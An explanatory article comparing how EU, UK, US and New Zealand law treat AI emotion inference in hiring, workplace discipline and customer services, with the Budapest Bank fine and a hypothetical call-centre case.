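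The narrow reading fits the rule's wording better, which matters because breaches carry such large fines, but the broad reading fits its purpose, because predicting what someone will do is even less certain than inferring how she feels. The dispute may matter less in practice than it seems, because a tool that predicts resignations from faces will often infer boredom or frustration first, which the ban already covers.

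It is also unclear whether the ban covers emotion inference as a side feature, for example in a program that mainly transcribes meetings. The ban covers using a system to infer emotions as well as selling one, so a recruiter who uploads a recording to a general-purpose language model and asks how the applicant seems is probably in breach, whatever the model's maker designed it for.

### Recruitment in the United States, the UK and New Zealand

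American employers may generally use emotion inference in hiring if they comply with employment, disability and state privacy laws. HireVue, the best-known vendor to give up part of the practice, did so without a court order. The company runs video interviews for large employers and used to score some applicants partly on their facial movements. In November 2019 EPIC, a campaign group that wants governments to ban emotion recognition in all contexts, complained about HireVue to the Federal Trade Commission. In January 2021 HireVue announced that it had removed facial analysis from new assessments. It said its language analysis had improved so much that the visual analysis no longer added significant value.

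HireVue continued to assess what applicants said, and it still faces complaints. In March 2025, the American Civil Liberties Union filed a complaint about the deaf Intuit employee under discrimination law, with Colorado's civil rights agency and the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. In *Deyerler v. HireVue*, job seekers allege that the company collected the geometry of their faces without the consent that Illinois's biometric privacy law requires. A federal judge largely refused to dismiss that case in February 2024.

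Another applicant, Brendan Baker, sued the pharmacy chain CVS in Massachusetts over a HireVue interview. He alleged that CVS used software from Affectiva to analyse his face and voice and help judge his integrity, which would make the software an illegal lie detector under state law. A federal judge let his case proceed in February 2024, and the parties later settled.

These claimants had to fit their objections into laws about discrimination, consent or lie detection. An applicant whose face a tool misread might have no claim if there was no discrimination or missing consent form. Illinois requires employers to explain how AI will analyse a video interview and to get the applicant's consent first. California's employment regulations warn that tools which assess tone of voice or facial expressions may discriminate. Neither state requires employers to have corroborating evidence before they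 reject an applicant. The rights to human review in California and Colorado depend on the conditions described earlier.

In the UK, the hotel's tool falls mainly under general data protection law. Biometric data count as special category data only when an organisation uses them to identify someone uniquely, so a tool that labels a voice "unenthusiastic" without working out whose voice it is usually doesn't process such data. The hotel could therefore let the tool reject applicants automatically if it had a lawful basis and offered the safeguards in Article 22C. However, if the tool labelled an applicant "depressed", it would be inferring something about their health, and the hotel would need their explicit consent or a ground of substantial public interest. An applicant who wants the job is not very free to refuse consent.

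The hotel must also show that its use of the data is fair and necessary. In October 2022 the ICO's deputy commissioner, Stephen Bonner, warned that emotion analysis technologies "may not work yet, or indeed ever", and said the regulator had not seen one that met data protection requirements. No law bans the tool by name, but a British hotel that rejected someone because of an uncorroborated label from an untested tool would struggle to defend the decision.

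New Zealand's privacy commissioner issued a much broader rule. The Biometric Processing Privacy Code 2025, in force since 3 November 2025, bars organisations from using biometric information to infer someone's personality, mood, emotion, intention or mental state, with narrow exceptions for purposes such as accessibility and serious threats to life or health. Organisations that already used biometrics had until 3 August 2026 to comply. The code explicitly covers intentions, which avoids the European dispute, and it protects customers as well as workers. Like the EU's ban, it does not cover text.

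### Discipline

The EU's ban also applies after someone is hired. According to Lewis Silkin, the Commission's examples of banned uses include cameras that track the emotions of supermarket staff, voice recognition that monitors call-centre workers for anger, and a system that detects emotional tone in hybrid meetings to prevent conflict. A broadcaster may, however, count how often its newsreaders smile at the camera. An employer that disciplines someone because of a banned reading broke the act when it took the reading, and a fair hearing afterwards cannot undo that breach.

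A haulage company may still use software to detect that a driver is tired, because the act treats fatigue and pain as physical states, not emotions. Stress is harder to classify, but Wolters Kluwer infers from the guidelines that the Commission treats it as an emotion, so an employer could monitor it only under one of the exceptions. Safety might justify monitoring stress on a building site, where a mistake could kill someone, but the employer would first have to consider less intrusive methods. An office wellness programme that looks for burnout or depression does not count as medical use.

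In the Commission's view, safety means protecting life and health, not property, so a shop could not use the exception to look for nervous cashiers who might be stealing. Employers also may not reuse the data. If a lawful safety system detects panic in a crane operator, it can stop the crane, but a manager cannot cite the panic at a disciplinary hearing.

Under another apparent exception in the guidelines, an employer may use emotion recognition to train staff if the results are not shared with the personnel department and do not affect assessment, promotion or the working relationship. Technology's Legal Edge notes that this exception is not in the act itself. A court may therefore reject it. The blog gives the hypothetical example of a technology company that uses software to compare the sales calls of its best and worst performers, while also ranking everyone on a monthly leaderboard and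 paying commission. If a low-ranked employee later sued over a poor review, the company would struggle to prove that the emotional readings had played no part.

People who work through apps get wider protection from Article 7 of the Platform Work Directive. Platforms may not use automated monitoring or decision-making systems to process any personal data about a worker's emotional or psychological state. The rule applies from the start of recruitment and covers systems that only support a human's decision. It applies even when the data isn't biometric, and it has no medical or safety exception. Once national laws put the rule into effect, a delivery platform will break it by using software to label a courier "aggressive" based on his chat messages. A supermarket that did the same with an employee's emails would not breach Article 5(1)(f), but it would still have to comply with the GDPR.

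### Access to services

EU lawmakers banned emotion inference at work and in education partly because employers and schools have much power over the people they watch. By contrast, a shopper who dislikes a store's cameras can usually go elsewhere. Customer-facing systems are therefore lawful but high-risk, and the main duties for these systems, including human oversight, will apply from 2 December 2027. Article 50 of the act already requires organisations to tell people when they are exposed to an emotion recognition system, except in some lawful criminal investigations.

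The argument about power is weaker for essential services. Someone who depends on a benefit can't go to a rival benefits office, and a customer with only one willing insurer is not much better off. While the act was still a proposal, Europe's data protection authorities called for a stricter rule, a general prohibition with exceptions for certain health or research uses, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Lawmakers adopted only part of this.

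The review a customer is entitled to depends on how the organisation uses the inference. If a company moves an angry caller up the queue, the effect is probably too small to trigger Article 22 of the GDPR. If software refuses an insurance claim because the caller sounded nervous, Article 22 applies, and the insurer may not automate the refusal unless an exception applies. If a claims handler makes the decision, the AI Act doesn't expressly require corroboration. The insurer would still have to show under the GDPR that the analysis was fair and proportionate, which would be difficult, judging by the leading case.

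### Budapest Bank's call-back list

From May 2018, Budapest Bank used software to analyse recordings of its customer service calls. Each night the software searched the new recordings for keywords and used the speed, volume and pitch of callers' speech, and the length of their pauses, to guess how they had felt. The European Data Protection Board's *Data protection issues arising in connection with the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports that the software then ranked customers by how likely they were to be dissatisfied or angry. Designated employees chose customers from the list, and customer service staff called them to ask what was wrong. The bank kept the results with the recordings for 45 days.

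This was a mild use of emotion inference, since the label only prompted an inquiry, a person decided whom to call, and the customer could explain. Even so, Hungary's data protection authority (NAIH) decided on 8 February 2022 that the bank had seriously infringed many articles of the GDPR. It fined the bank 250 million forints (reported as roughly €650,000 to €700,000), the authority's highest fine at the time.

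Secrecy was the most obvious fault. In its privacy notice, the bank mentioned quality control and preventing complaints but disclosed nothing of substance about voice analysis. Lewis Silkin's *Budapest Bank stung with fine for carrying out emotional AI analysis incorrectly* (2022) reports the bank's argument that telling callers would make the introduction to each call too long. Customers also had no way to object. According to DLA Piper, the bank had decided that it couldn't provide proper notice or a right to object, and had known for years that it was not doing so.

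The bank's own assessment found that the analysis posed a high risk to customers, but it offered no real measures to reduce that risk. The bank claimed a legitimate interest in keeping its customers and working efficiently, but did not properly weigh this against the customers' interests. NAIH rejected the argument that needing fewer staff was enough to justify the intrusion. The bank did not know which features the software used to rank the calls, and the developer treated the details of its analysis as a trade secret.

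NAIH doubted that the software worked, because the software had found no recognisable emotion in 91.96% of cases. Chambers' *The Current Regulatory Framework for AI-driven Voice Analytics* suggests that software could be useful even if it finds only 10% of the angry or desperate customers. The figure is weak evidence for either view. Out of 1,000 calls, the software would have reported an emotion in about 80, which could be accurate if most of the other callers were calm, but nearly useless if 300 of them were furious. The bank had to show that the software was effective, and to do so it would have needed to check a sample of calls against the customers' own accounts of how they felt.

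The software also analysed the bank's staff, to help assess and develop nearly 180 call-centre employees. NAIH objected that the bank lacked adequate safeguards for these employees, whose subordinate position made them vulnerable. Under the AI Act, the bank could now analyse a customer's emotions if it complied with the GDPR and the rules for high-risk systems, but it could not analyse the employee's emotions on the same call to assess performance.

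Lawyers disagree about when the decision allows emotion-based voice analysis. DLA Piper reports that only freely given, informed consent can justify it. CMS's *Hungary data authority issues heavy fine for the use of AI* says that NAIH only hinted at this and did not rule AI analysis of calls unlawful in itself. DLA Piper's *What we can learn from the case* interprets the full decision as accepting emotional assessment only in rare situations, such as some patient treatment. Under all of these readings, a bank that wants to continue needs to tell callers before the analysis starts and let them refuse without losing the telephone service.

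The accounts also differ on whether the bank made automated decisions. Lewis Silkin says NAIH found that it did, because the ranking influenced the staff, and calls this a questionable reading of a rule about decisions based "solely" on automation. However, the European Data Protection Board does not list Article 22 among the infringements. The case is therefore weak authority on how much human review is enough, but better evidence that human review does not excuse secret or disproportionate analysis.

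NAIH ordered the bank to stop processing customers' emotional states unless it could comply with the GDPR in doing so. Liber and Bereczki (2025) report in *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* that a court later upheld the decision. If a call-back list was disproportionate, refusing service based on the same kind of analysis would be much harder to defend.

From 2007, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions ran trials of software that analysed benefit claimants' voices for signs of stress, to help officials decide whose claims to examine more closely. It abandoned the software in 2010 because the trials had not shown that it worked reliably. UK law still has no specific ban on such a tool, so the legality of a new version would depend on the same data protection and equality rules that apply to hiring.

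### A call-centre agent flagged as "hostile"

Suppose an insurer's software analyses its agents' voices and marks one agent's call "hostile", with a score of 82 out of 100. It is her second flag this month, and her manager is considering a written warning. The manager doesn't yet know that the customer was hard of hearing and had asked the agent to speak up.

| Step | EU | UK | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
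| Record the call | Lawful with a legal basis and clear notice | The same | Lawful if everyone on the call knows and agrees |
| Label her voice "hostile" | Banned | No specific ban, but the insurer must show it is fair and necessary | Allowed, with written consent if the software creates a voiceprint |
| Search the transcript for insults | Outside the ban, but within the GDPR | Lawful if fair and necessary | Allowed, with notice if the insurer uses AI in discipline |
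| Warn her because of the flag alone | Relies on a banned inference | Hard to defend as fair | Usually lawful with notice, unless the result is discriminatory |
| Warn her for what she said, after hearing her side | Lawful if the evidence is | Lawful if the process is fair | Lawful |

An EU insurer cannot make the tool lawful by calling hostility an attitude, since the Commission treats attitudes as emotions. It may detect that the agent raised her voice, because the act treats a raised voice as a readily apparent characteristic. It may also use emotion recognition on the customer, for example to offer the agent help with an abusive caller, if it does not analyse the agent's voice. Where the phone system records each speaker on a separate channel, the insurer can do this by giving the software only the customer's channel.

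If an EU manager listens to the call because a banned tool flagged it, and hears a real insult, the AI Act does not settle whether the insurer can use the recording. National courts decide that, and they may allow it. In June 2023 Germany's Federal Labour Court held that an employer could generally rely on footage of deliberate misconduct from open video surveillance even if the surveillance had breached data protection rules. The insurer might therefore win the employment case and still be fined for using the tool.

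If a British insurer dismissed her, she could claim unfair dismissal at an employment tribunal, provided she had worked there long enough. Under *British Home Stores v Burchell* (1978), the employer must genuinely believe that she committed the misconduct, have reasonable grounds for that belief, and have carried out a reasonable investigation. If the manager who dismissed her saw only the score, the insurer would probably fail the last two requirements. She may also have a discrimination claim if the software makes more mistakes with her accent, or with a disability that affects her speech.

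In Illinois, most private employees work at will, so the insurer can usually dismiss her for a poor reason as long as it isn't illegal. Since January 2026 the insurer has had to tell employees when it uses AI in discipline or dismissal, and it may not use AI in a way that discriminates. Neither rule entitles her to a human review or requires corroborating evidence. The federal Employee Polygraph Protection Act counts a voice stress analyser as a lie detector, so the insurer could face more trouble for inferring from her voice that she lied than for inferring that she was hostile.

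An insurer cannot necessarily avoid the stricter of these legal systems by having its headquarters elsewhere. In its note on the Commission's draft guidelines for high-risk AI systems, Faegre Drinker (2026) warns that US and UK companies may be directly subject to the EU's rules when they assess candidates based in the EU. A London insurer with agents in Dublin should assume that the ban covers those agents too.

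A fair employer would need much the same evidence in all three places. Someone who has not seen the flag should listen to the whole call, including the customer's side, along with several of the agent's other calls and some of her colleagues' calls. The agent should get the recording and give her account before the manager decides. The manager should identify the conduct rule the agent is supposed to have broken and check how the insurer treated other agents who said similar things. This case would end once the listener heard the customer ask the agent to speak up.

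The insurer doesn't need emotion inference to find bad calls either, although random checks have limits. Chambers reports that call centres can check only about 1 to 2% of calls without automation. If an agent takes 1,000 calls a month, a manager might hear 20. If the agent insults customers in one call in ten, there is about a 12% chance (0.9^20) that all 20 are clean, so the manager will probably catch her. If she does it in one call in a hundred, the chance is about 82%, and the insurer will have to rely on customers' complaints or a search of the transcripts. Either source gives the manager particular words to quote in a warning letter, which the agent can dispute.
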